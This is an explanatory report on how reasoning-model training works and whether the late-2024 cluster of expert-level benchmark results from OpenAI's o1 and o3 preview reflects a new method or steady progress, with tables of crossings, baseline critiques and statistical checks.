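# Reasoning-model training and the late-2024 cluster of expert-level benchmark results

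## Reasoning models, expert baselines and the shapes a trend can take

Reasoning models are large language models that write out a long stretch of working before they answer. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024 and announced a much stronger successor, o3, on 20 December. Over those 99 days, OpenAI's new models reached or passed the scores of human specialists on several well-known tests. On 12 September, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, a stronger version of o1-preview still in development, had beaten specialists with PhDs on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology. On 20 December, OpenAI showed o3 scoring 96.7% on the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, according to software developer Simon Willison's live blog. GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, had solved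 about a tenth of the same exam.

People who accept these scores still disagree about why they arrived so close together. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report on o3's results on visual puzzles, described a "step-function increase in AI capabilities" and argued that more computing power could not have brought the older GPT-4 to the same scores. A 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, placed reasoning models in a longer trend of successive innovations that widen the range of tasks AI systems can do. If a new method caused the cluster, the next jump depends on another new method, whereas steady progress would have let a forecaster predict the cluster from the older trend and the position of the thresholds.

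### How reasoning training works

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge corpus. OpenAI (2024) reported in its December system card, a safety report on a model, that the corpus for the o1 family combined public web data, scientific literature, paywalled archives and datasets built in-house. The model before any further training is called the base model.

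Pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity, measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. It is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and with a probability of one quarter the loss would be 1.39.

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. Older models could produce one when asked to work step by step, but Epoch AI's essay describes sharply diminishing returns as the chains grew longer. Reasoning training changed that by using reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, to reward chains of thought that end in answers a checker can confirm. A reasoning model has had this training and writes at length before answering.

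Microsoft published the settings for its small model Phi-4-reasoning, and a second Epoch AI essay, on how far reasoning training can scale, explains them. At each training step, the model received 64 problems and wrote eight attempts at each, 512 in all. The attempts at one problem differ because the model picks each next word partly at random, so some take a good approach and others do not.

A checker then marks the model's attempts. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that published its method in detail, used simple rules for this when it trained an experimental model named DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and no human graded the reasoning. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the code the model wrote, and it also rewarded attempts that followed a required format.

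The last part of the step changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes. Leaving the format reward aside, suppose that two of the eight attempts at a problem succeed and score 1, while the other six score 0. The average is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), rescales these differences and uses them to adjust the weights, making the text of the two successful attempts more probable and the text of the six failures less so. The model learns only from problems it solves some of the time. If it always or never solves a problem, every attempt scores exactly the average and the weights don't change. Phi-4-reasoning went through 90 of these steps, with roughly 46,000 attempts in total. Epoch AI estimates that this took under 0.01% of the computation used for its pretraining.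 This figure makes the method look somewhat more efficient than it was, because Microsoft had first trained the model on worked examples from OpenAI's o3-mini, itself a reasoning model.

Because the reward depends only on the outcome, habits that lead to right answers become more common, including habits no one set out to teach. DeepSeek reported that R1-Zero's answers grew longer and its scores rose during training. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the company's models, found that phrases such as "wait" or "alternatively" often mark where the model reconsiders something it has already written.

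The method is also limited to problems whose answers a machine can easily check. Mathematics and programming provide many such problems, as do exam questions with a single right answer, the form many benchmarks take. OpenAI's own comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o fits this limit. Human raters preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but did not prefer it on some natural-language tasks.

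Inference compute is the computation a model uses each time it answers, and it grows with the length of the chain of thought and the number of attempts. A score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much compute was used. On the 2024 AIME, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. ARC Prize measured o3 at 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle, at an estimated cost of $26 each, and at 87.5% with 1,024 attempts and about 172 times the computation, at an estimated $4,560 each.

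Increases in inference compute make it hard to credit reasoning training with the whole gain. When o3 came out, OpenAI (2025) stated that it had increased both the training compute for reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning at inference by another factor of ten. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) points out that heavier reinforcement learning, more inference compute and written-out reasoning all arrived within the same few months, so a change in the trend at that time cannot by itself show which of them was responsible. The size of such a change can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to match the benefit of a new method. A method that helped a model as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have a gain of 10.

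### Release dates, expert baselines and crossings

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024 together with o1-mini, a smaller model that cost 80% less to use (OpenAI, 2024). Full o1 followed on 5 December, at the start of a series of daily announcements called "12 Days of OpenAI" (VentureBeat, 2024). The series ended on 20 December with a preview of o3, which selected outside researchers were to receive first for safety testing (VentureBeat, 2024). OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025.

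An expert baseline is the score of human specialists on a benchmark, as measured by a named study. OpenAI recruited PhDs to provide one for GPQA Diamond. Many of the human scores reported beside model scores are weaker baselines. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's paper on its main reasoning model, compares AIME results with the average of all human competitors, and AIME is a contest for high-school students. A model that beats that average has outscored the average competitor, but has not been shown to match experts.

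A crossing is the first date on which any model's reported score equals or exceeds the expert baseline. This can be months before the model is released. OpenAI published o1's results in September and released the model in December. For o3 the gap was almost four months, and OpenAI later confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was not the version ARC Prize had tested. Counting by release date would spread the cluster into the spring of 2025 and make it look less sudden.

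The frontier is the best score any model has achieved up to a given date. It can only rise or stay flat, so it moves in steps even when the work behind it is continuous.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Crossings on separate tests are hard to add up, because each test has its own difficulty and most of them stop being informative within a few years, once the best models get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's answer to this: a single ability scale, estimated from models' scores on many benchmarks. It borrows a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, a logistic curve with two parameters for each benchmark:

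expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how quickly the score rises as capability passes D.

Two benchmarks can have the same difficulty but different slopes. WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, the puzzle test that ARC Prize runs, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 140, the WeirdML exponent is 0.08 × 5.4 = 0.43, and the formula gives an expected score of 39%. The same model's expected score on ARC-AGI is about 25%. At a capability of 150, the expected scores are 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same ten points of capability add 20 percentage points on one test and 47 on the other. The late-2024 results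 should be read with this in mind, because scores on a steep benchmark can go from poor to excellent while the underlying capability grows at an ordinary pace.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from scores alone. The calculation uses no release dates or compute figures, so a bend in the index over time cannot come from an assumption about time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations as one of its uses. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025, at 150.

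Equal gains on the ECI may not be equal gains in capability, which matters for arguments about jumps. A forum post, *General capability*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same increment of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from modelling choices. A jump of six ECI points may therefore not appear as a jump on another scale. The time horizon from the research organisation METR is a useful second measure because it has a natural unit. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% reliability. When the ECI launched, a gain of five points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon.

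### Three shapes of a trend

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best model scores 130 on some index and that the top score has been rising by 10 points a year. Then a new training method arrives.

| Shape | That day | 3 months later | 1 year later | 2 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth trend: 10 points a year throughout | 130 | 132.5 | 140 | 150 |
| Level shift: 6 points at once, then 10 a year | 136 | 138.5 | 146 | 156 |
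| Slope change: 16 points a year from that day | 130 | 134 | 146 | 162 |

Under a smooth trend, a line through the old results still runs through the new ones two years later, and the new method was just one of the things that kept progress on its usual course. A level shift is a one-time upward step, after which progress resumes at its old rate. Two years later, the results are still six points above the old line, a constant lead of about seven months. A slope change is a lasting increase or decrease in the rate of progress. Here the rate increases, so after two years the results are 12 points above the old line, a lead of more than a year, and the gap is still widening.

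A breakpoint is the date at which a fitted line changes slope or level. Finding a breakpoint is easier than identifying which type of change occurred. In the table, the level shift is well ahead after three months, but both altered trends are at exactly 146 after one year, so someone who looked only at that year's best score could not tell them apart. A real trend can also combine a level shift with a steeper slope, and that combination fitted best for three of the four measures that Epoch AI examined in 2026.

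A cluster of crossings does little on its own to establish which shape the trend took. The smooth trend climbs 2.7 points in 99 days, so it can produce a cluster in that time only if the expert baselines lie within 2.7 points of one another. The steeper line climbs 4.3 points over the same period, and the level shift passes every baseline between 130 and 136 in a single day. Much of the argument about late 2024 therefore depends on how closely the baselines were spaced and how frontier scores moved in the months and years afterwards.

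One view is that capability rose at its usual rate through late 2024 and happened to reach several expert baselines that were close together. A second is that reasoning training raised the frontier once, after which the old rate resumed. A third is that reasoning training has sped up progress ever since by giving developers something new to scale up.

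## Which benchmarks passed expert level between 2023 and 2025, and when

The table below lists eight crossings of expert level between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, five of them in the 99 days from 12 September to 20 December 2024. This cluster is looser than it appears, because two of the five results needed unusually heavy computation, and two came from a preview of o3 that was not the model OpenAI later released.

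The table includes benchmarks that have dated model scores and a published score for human specialists or top competitors. This rule excludes GSM8K, for example, a set of school mathematics problems whose human score comes from annotators with bachelor's degrees. It would also exclude ARC-AGI-1, the version of ARC Prize's puzzles that o3 took in December 2024, because the puzzles need no expertise and the usual human score of 77% is the average of paid online workers. The table includes ARC-AGI-1 anyway because o3's result was so prominent, and the counts further down show the effect of leaving it out.

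Most of the human scores come from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which gathered published baselines to place people and models on one scale. These baselines vary a lot in quality. The 90% for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, is the score of one person who had won three gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). The 89.8% for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is an estimate from the paper that introduced the benchmark.

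Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives the best models' scores as of June 2024, and OpenAI's September post gives o1's. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's Substack, collected the scores that OpenAI announced for o3 in December. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey by a university institute, provides the later results and the baseline for MMMU, a set of college-level questions that combine text with diagrams and charts.

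| Benchmark | Human baseline | Last frontier score below it | First score at or above it | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Median expert virologist | 16.8%, 43rd percentile of experts (GPT-4 Turbo, 2023) | 25.4%, 61st percentile | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 |
| MMLU | 89.8%, authors' estimate | 88.7% (GPT-4o, by June 2024) | 90.4% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 at the latest |
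| GPQA Diamond | 69.7%, PhDs recruited by OpenAI | 59.4% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024) | 77.3% | o1, 12 September 2024 |
| MATH | 90%, a three-time IMO gold medallist | 76.6% (GPT-4o, by June 2024) | 94.8% | o1, 12 September 2024 |
| AIME 2024 | Top 500 US students | 1.8 of 15 (GPT-4o) | 13.9 of 15 | o1, 12 September 2024 |
| Codeforces | Top 1% of competitors | 93rd percentile (o1 with extra programming training, 12 September 2024) | About 175th of 168,000 | o3 preview, 20 December 2024 |
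| ARC-AGI-1 | 77%, average online worker | 32% (o1) | 87.5% | o3 preview, 20 December 2024 |
| IMO | Gold medal | 28 points, silver (2024) | 35 points, gold | Gemini Deep Think, July 2025 |
| FrontierMath | Roughly 30–50%, Epoch AI's estimate | 25.2% (o3 preview, December 2024) | None by mid-2025 | – |
| MMMU | 88.6%, best human expert | 88.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, February 2026) | None by February 2026 | – |

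The two earliest dates are the least certain. The Virology Capabilities Test, which measures practical knowledge of virology, is newer than most of the models in its results, so its date here is the release date of the model that passed. On MMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the baseline only when it wrote out its reasoning first. Without that step, Anthropic measured 88.7%, just below the baseline.

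### GPQA's expert figures

Four expert scores for GPQA are in circulation, from two groups of people and two sets of questions. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the scores for the full benchmark of 448 four-way multiple-choice questions. Specialists who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting problems they identified in retrospect. Skilled non-specialists scored 34%, even though they spent over half an hour per question on average and could search the web freely.

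Developers usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, so human scores on the full benchmark are not a fair comparison. Diamond consists of questions that specialists got right and most non-specialists got wrong. This selection lowers the non-specialists' score to 21.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and raises the specialists' score to 81.2%.

The PhDs OpenAI recruited scored 69.7%. The table uses their score because they had no part in choosing the questions, which makes it the better guide to how a specialist seeing the questions for the first time would do. This score also has weaknesses. OpenAI published the comparison on the same day as the model that beat the PhDs, and it did not report in its post how many it recruited or how much time they had.

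When models answer each question once, the date they first passed expert level is the same for every expert baseline except 81.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 59.4% in June 2024, and on 12 September OpenAI reported 73.3% for o1-preview and 77.3% for o1. Those results passed the 65%, 69.7% and 74% baselines on the same day. No model passed the 81.2% baseline until 20 December, when o3 scored 87.7%. This is why Stanford HAI names o3 as the first model to beat the experts, while OpenAI names o1.

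Claude 3.5 Sonnet is one more exception if majority voting counts. When Anthropic asked it each question 32 times and took the most common answer, its score rose to 67.2%, above the 65% expert figure. By that measure, a model without reasoning training had already passed expert level in June. However, the 65% figure comes from a different mix of questions, which was easier for non-specialists and harder for experts than the one Claude answered.

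The margins are also thin. On 198 questions, a score near 77% has a standard error of about three percentage points. o1 beat the 74% figure by about one standard error and OpenAI's recruits by about two and a half, before allowing for error in the human score. Later models scored much higher. The top score on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard is 95.45% as of September 2026, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

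### Mathematics and programming contests

Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, ranks everyone who takes part, so a top-competitor baseline could be set almost anywhere. In OpenAI's simulated contests, which allowed ten submissions per problem, GPT-4o scored in the 11th percentile of human competitors, o1-preview in the 62nd, o1 in the 89th, and a version of o1 with further programming training in the 93rd. In December, o3's rating would have placed it about 175th among some 168,000 people, or roughly the top 0.1%, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Models passed the median competitor and the top 10% on 12 September, and the top 1% on 20 December. Both dates fall within the 99 days, so the choice of baseline matters little for the cluster.

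The date of the AIME crossing depends more on how many attempts the model had at each problem. With 1,000 attempts per problem, o1 scored 13.9 out of 15, which OpenAI said would place it among the top 500 students in the country and above the cutoff for the next round. OpenAI gave no national rank for o1's single-attempt average of 11.1. Excluding the 1,000-attempt run moves the crossing to 20 December, when o3 scored about 14.5 out of 15.

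On MATH, o1 scored 94.8% with one attempt per problem. The model people could use that day, o1-preview, scored 85.5%, below the 90% baseline. Older scores are hard to compare. GPT-4o scored 60.3% in OpenAI's September post and 76.6% in Anthropic's June table, so o1's improvement over it was anywhere from 18 to 35 points. Both GPT-4o scores are below 90%, so the discrepancy doesn't change the date when the baseline was passed.

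OpenAI also entered a version of o1 in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, it scored 213 points, in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal. Human contestants don't get 10,000 submissions, so this result doesn't count as passing expert level.

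### The o3 preview and the o3 that OpenAI released

Outside organisations that tested the o3 released in April 2025 got much lower scores than the December preview had. On ARC-AGI-1, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports 41% for the released model on low compute and 53% on medium, while the preview scored 75.7% in its cheaper run and 87.5% in its most expensive one. Only the most expensive run passed the 77% line, and it was still 10.5 points below the 98% that ARC Prize recorded for a panel of science and engineering graduates.

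In a post quoted by BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, ARC Prize gave two reasons for the drop. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products, and every version on sale used less computation than the preview ARC Prize had tested. ARC Prize had also noted in December that OpenAI trained the preview on the benchmark's public training puzzles, which was another advantage.

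Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) makes the fullest case for discounting the ARC-AGI-1 result. The high-compute run of o3 used more than 1,000 times the inference compute of o1's cheapest run, and OpenAI had not tuned o1 on the puzzles, so the comparison was unequal. The essay estimates that each year better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold and hardware gets about 1.4 times cheaper, which together reduce the cost about fourfold. At that rate, a thousandfold difference in cost takes five years to disappear, so the rise from 32% to 88% represents roughly five years of progress at constant cost rather than three months.

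The five-year figure looks too long in hindsight, although the objection to like-for-like comparison holds. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor test, according to Stanford HAI. That score comes without a cost per puzzle, so it doesn't directly test the estimate, but it suggests that the December result was an early and expensive example of an ability that arrived fairly soon.

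FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original math problems, ranging from undergraduate to research level. The best earlier models had solved about 2% of them. The preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 25.2% (The Decoder, *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*). In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released model and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

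Part of that difference comes from the test itself. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI had probably used an earlier version with 180 problems, while Epoch used a later one with 290. The later version is harder because the share of research-level problems rose from 25% to 40%, while undergraduate problems fell from 25% to 20% and graduate problems from 50% to 40%. If a model solves the same fraction of each type on both versions, its new score must be at least four-fifths of its old one, because the shares of the two easier types each shrank by a fifth and the share of the hardest type grew. Four-fifths of 25.2% is about 20%, so the change in the mix explains at most five of the fifteen points. The rest has to come from the model, the amount of computation or the way OpenAI ran the test.

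OpenAI also had access that outsiders lacked. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems and can see them and their solutions, apart from a holdout set. This access does not show that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it is a reason to give the outside test more weight.

Neither score reached expert level, as far as anyone has measured it. Epoch AI ran a competition at MIT in which eight teams, made up of about forty strong undergraduates and subject specialists, had four and a half hours and internet access to work on 23 of the problems. The average team solved 19%, and the teams together solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini, a small reasoning model, solved five problems, or 22%, which is less than one problem more than the average team. Epoch AI then reweighted the human results to match the difficulty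 of the whole benchmark and got 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. This adjustment probably overstates human performance, because the same method predicts 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch AI still considered 30–50% the most informative baseline and expected AI to pass it by the end of 2025.

### Crossings by quarter

The table below shows the number of crossings in each quarter under four sets of rules. Dating o3 by its release moves its crossings from 20 December 2024 to 16 April 2025. It also removes ARC-AGI-1, since the released model scored well below 77%. Leaving out heavy-compute runs also removes ARC-AGI-1, and it delays the AIME crossing until o3.

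| Quarter | As announced | o3 dated by release | Heavy-compute runs left out | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, all four quarters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q1 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q2 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q3 2024 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Q4 2024 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Q1 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 2025 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Q3 2025 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Q4 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

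For the Q2 2025 entries, we assume that the released o3 kept its place in the top 1% on Codeforces and, for the last column, its standing on AIME. Another company's model may have reached those levels a few weeks earlier.

When dated by announcement, the crossings clearly cluster, with five of the eight falling in the 99 days, which are 9% of the three years. Leaving out the heavy-compute runs reduces this to four of seven, still a large share for so short a period. Using release dates weakens the cluster more. With both changes, two crossings fall in the third quarter of 2024, none in the fourth and two in the spring of 2025, which looks more like a busy eight months than a sudden burst. If o1 is also dated by its release, on 5 December, the MATH crossing moves into the fourth quarter. Of the three crossings on 12 September, only GPQA Diamond then keeps its date, because o1-preview, which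 went on sale that day, had passed it too.

Announcement dates are better for explaining what caused the cluster, because they mark when a model could first do the task. The o3 that OpenAI released was cheaper than the one it announced, and its lower scores mostly reflect that product choice. Release dates show when the public could use these abilities. Heavy-compute runs need separate treatment, since they mix the effect of a new model with that of using more compute per answer.

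Another weakness of the counts is that all five crossings in the cluster come from OpenAI, which decided what results to announce and when. Announcing several in one post makes them look simultaneous. The three crossings on 12 September are three measurements of a single model.

Progress looks more gradual when the baselines are pooled. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups of people as if they were models and placed them on the same scale, using the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. On its technical and scientific tests, frontier models passed average people in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025, when Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled the experts' estimated capability of 2.54. A committee of experts, at 2.97, was still ahead of GPT-5, at 2.81. On this evidence, frontier models were between the skilled-generalist and domain-expert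 levels in late 2024. These estimates are rough because most of the groups have only two to four scores each, and the expert group's scores include the inflated 81.2% for GPQA Diamond.

### Which kinds of task clustered

The cluster consists of competition mathematics, competitive programming, multiple-choice science and one set of visual puzzles. In all of these, a program can mark the final answer, which reasoning training also requires. Models reached expert level later in mathematics that requires a written proof. At the IMO, Google DeepMind reached silver-medal level in 2024 with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, and gold in 2025 with Gemini Deep Think, seven months after the o3 preview. According to Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), the contest's official judges marked the AI solutions by the same criteria as the human ones.

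Models stayed below the human level throughout the period on several tests that rely on images or on operating a computer. OpenAI called o1 the first model to be competitive with human experts on MMMU, at 78.2%, but the best human expert had scored 88.6%, and no model had matched that by February 2026. On OSWorld, where models carry out tasks on a real desktop, accuracy rose from about 12% to 66.3%, still about six points below computer science students who did not know the software. Models were even further behind at reading analogue clocks. In March 2026, the best model read them correctly about half the time, compared with 90% for people.

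Results in biology were mixed. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 on multiple-choice questions about practical research tasks. In most cases the model did significantly worse than human experts. GPQA is also multiple-choice, so that format alone is not enough for a model to match experts. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not had reasoning training, so the result does not show how o1 would have done.

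Models had already passed the median expert on the Virology Capabilities Test before late 2024. Between October and December 2024, the best score rose from 33.6%, by the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to 35.4%, by o1. That 1.8-point gain moved the best score from the 75th percentile of virologists to the 89th. The previous gain, from 26.9% to 33.6%, was nearly four times as large but moved it up only six percentiles. o1's small gain passed so many virologists because many of them had scored between 33.6% and 35.4%.

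## The case that steady progress produced the cluster

In this view, steady progress explains the late-2024 cluster without a new method. Benchmark authors design tests to challenge the best models of their day, so expert thresholds lie close together. Scores climb fastest in the middle of a test's range, which makes ordinary progress look abrupt. A crossing can happen only on the day a company releases or announces a model, and a strong model passes several tests at once. Each claim is true to some extent, but it is harder to tell whether together they can explain five crossings in 99 days.

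### Why thresholds lie close together

A test that every model fails, or every model passes, cannot rank them, so test designers look for questions slightly too hard for the current best model. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes how designers choose questions with clear, checkable answers instead of drawing them at random from everything an expert might face. Capable models soon solve most of the questions, and the ranking of the best models then depends on the remaining hard questions near the frontier. Tests designed around the same leading model, which in 2023 was GPT-4, should therefore have expert thresholds at similar levels of ability.

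The dates fit this explanation poorly. Of the five benchmarks in the cluster, only GPQA dates from 2023. MATH appeared in March 2021 and ARC-AGI in November 2019, according to the list in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, while AIME and Codeforces are contests for people. A better version of the argument is that companies lose interest in a test once their models get nearly everything right, so the tests still in use in 2024 were mostly the ones GPT-4 had failed. Epoch AI's own collection similarly prioritizes benchmarks that models have not yet saturated. But this selection only removes thresholds below the best model's level. It does not bring those far above that level, such as FrontierMath's, any closer.

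When a benchmark's scores rise steeply with capability, a small improvement can take a model past several thresholds. On the ECI's logistic curve, one extra index point raises a score by α × *p* × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the current score. For ARC-AGI-1, that is 1.9 percentage points when the score is 10% and 5.3 when it is 50%, so a steadily improving model family will seem to progress slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Scores of 65% and 74% on that curve are only two index points apart, so the same model can pass different definitions of expert level. Something similar may have happened on GPQA, where o1 passed three expert baselines in one day.

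Real tests are less regular than the smooth curve. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the difficulty of each question in 25 benchmarks from the success rates of models of widely varying ability. In 10 of the benchmarks, questions would have to move an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. Some of the 25 had no questions across wide stretches of difficulty. The paper proves that a test can completely miss an improvement confined to such a gap, however often the model retakes it. Once ability moves past the gap, the score starts rising again, so steady growth looks sudden.

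These curves explain the size of a score gain better than its date. If expert level on a test requires an ability of 134, a steadily improving series of models reaches it on the same date whether the curve is steep or shallow. Steepness affects the cluster only by changing the ability that expert level requires on each test.

### A toy model with eight thresholds

Suppose the ability of the best possible model starts at 100 and rises by one point a month for three years. Eight tests have expert thresholds within that range. In the even version, the thresholds are 104, 108, 112 and so on up to 132. In the bunched version, five are at 119 through 123, and the other three are at 106, 112 and 130. Companies release a model either every month or every six months, and each new model has the best ability possible on its release date.

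| Thresholds | Releases | Most crossings in any 99 days |
|---|---|---|
| Even | Monthly | 1 |
| Even | Every six months | 2 |
| Bunched | Monthly | 4 |
| Bunched | Every six months | 5 |

Only the last combination matches the count for late 2024, and it has no jump in ability. The model released in month 18 has an ability of 118 and misses all five bunched thresholds. The next model, released in month 24, has an ability of 124 and passes all five on the same day.

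That result depends on chance timing. If the releases had come at abilities of 120 and 126, two of the five crossings would have fallen on one date and three on the other, six months apart. With releases six points apart and five thresholds spanning *w* points, the chance that a single release passes them all is 1 − *w*/6, or one in three for the four-point band here. With monthly releases, chance matters less, but the thresholds must be closer together. The five crossings always occur within 99 days if the band is three points wide, and never do if it is four points or wider.

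Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, longer than any model since, which is one reason the table of crossings is empty for 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The last large release before OpenAI announced o1 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 12 weeks earlier, so at most 12 weeks of ordinary progress could have built up in between. Epoch AI also checked whether release dates distort its trend lines. It joined successive record-holders with straight lines, so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress, and its main conclusions did not change.

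Epoch AI estimates that models without reasoning training raised the frontier by six index points a year. At that pace, the frontier would rise 1.6 points in 99 days and three points in the six months between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the o3 preview. Steady progress at that rate could have produced the cluster only if the five thresholds lay within about three points of one another.

The four benchmark thresholds seem to be far apart on Epoch AI's index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has an index score of 130 and scored 59.4% on GPQA Diamond, while o1-preview has an index score of 135.2 and scored 73.3%. A straight line between the two models reaches the 69.7% expert baseline at about 134. The same method puts the MATH baseline near 139. The top 1% on Codeforces falls somewhere between o1, at 142.3, and o3, at 146.8. For ARC-AGI-1, the difficulty and slope in Epoch AI's index imply that a score of 77% requires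 about 151. The four thresholds span 17 points, almost three years of progress at the older pace. Without ARC-AGI-1, which o3 passed only with very heavy computation, the other three still span at least eight points.

These positions are rough. The index's uncertainty range for o1-preview alone runs from 129.7 to 139.7, and the o3 value is for the released model, not the preview. Even so, the thresholds would have to be several times closer together than they appear for steady progress to explain the cluster. Defenders of steady progress therefore have to argue either that the pace before o1 was faster than six points a year or that the index measures progress poorly.

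### The odds of five crossings in 99 days

The cluster can also be compared with what chance would produce. The 99 days make up 9.03% of the 1,096 days from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Suppose that the eight crossings fell independently and that every day was equally likely. The number landing in the window then follows a binomial distribution:

P(5 or more of 8) = Σ C(8, *k*) × 0.0903^*k* × 0.9097^(8 − *k*), for *k* = 5 to 8, which is 0.00027

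The probability of five or more crossings is about 1 in 3,750. Almost all of it comes from the term for exactly five, 56 × 0.0903⁵ × 0.9097³ = 0.00025.

This figure makes the cluster look far more surprising than it is, because nobody chose the window in advance. It starts and ends on days when crossings happened. A fairer figure is the chance that at least one 99-day stretch in the three years would contain five or more crossings. Statisticians call this a scan statistic. When the cluster holds more than half of all the events, the exact probability is (*k*/*w* − *n* − 1) × *b* + 2*G*, where *k* is the size of the cluster, *n* the number of events, *w* the window's share of the period, *b* the chance of exactly *k* events in a fixed window, and *G* the chance of *k* or more. Here that gives (5/0.0903 − 9) × 0.000254 + 2 × 0.000266, or 1.2%.

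The length of the window was also chosen after seeing the data. Five crossings in six months would have looked like a cluster too, and the chance of that happening at some point in the three years is about 10%.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because the whole cluster comes from two models. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a single capability number for each model accounts for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a study of 56 benchmarks, cites earlier work in which models' rankings on many safety tests also closely followed their general capability.

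One way to allow for this is to count each model once. The eight crossings came from five models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, the o3 preview and Gemini Deep Think. Two of the five fall in the 99 days. The chance that at least two of *n* events fall within one window somewhere in the period is 1 − (1 − (*n* − 1)*w*)^*n*, or 89% for five events.

| Way of counting | In the 99 days | Chance for that window | Chance for some 99-day window |
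|---|---|---|---|
| As announced | 5 of 8 | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| Heavy-compute runs left out | 4 of 7 | 0.19% | 6.7% |
| Heavy-compute runs left out, o3 dated by release | 2 of 7 | 13% | Over 99% |
| As announced, each model counted once | 2 of 5 | 6.8% | 89% |

The timing alone is weak evidence of anything unusual, because two record-breaking models from one company within 99 days is an ordinary thing to see at some point in a three-year period.

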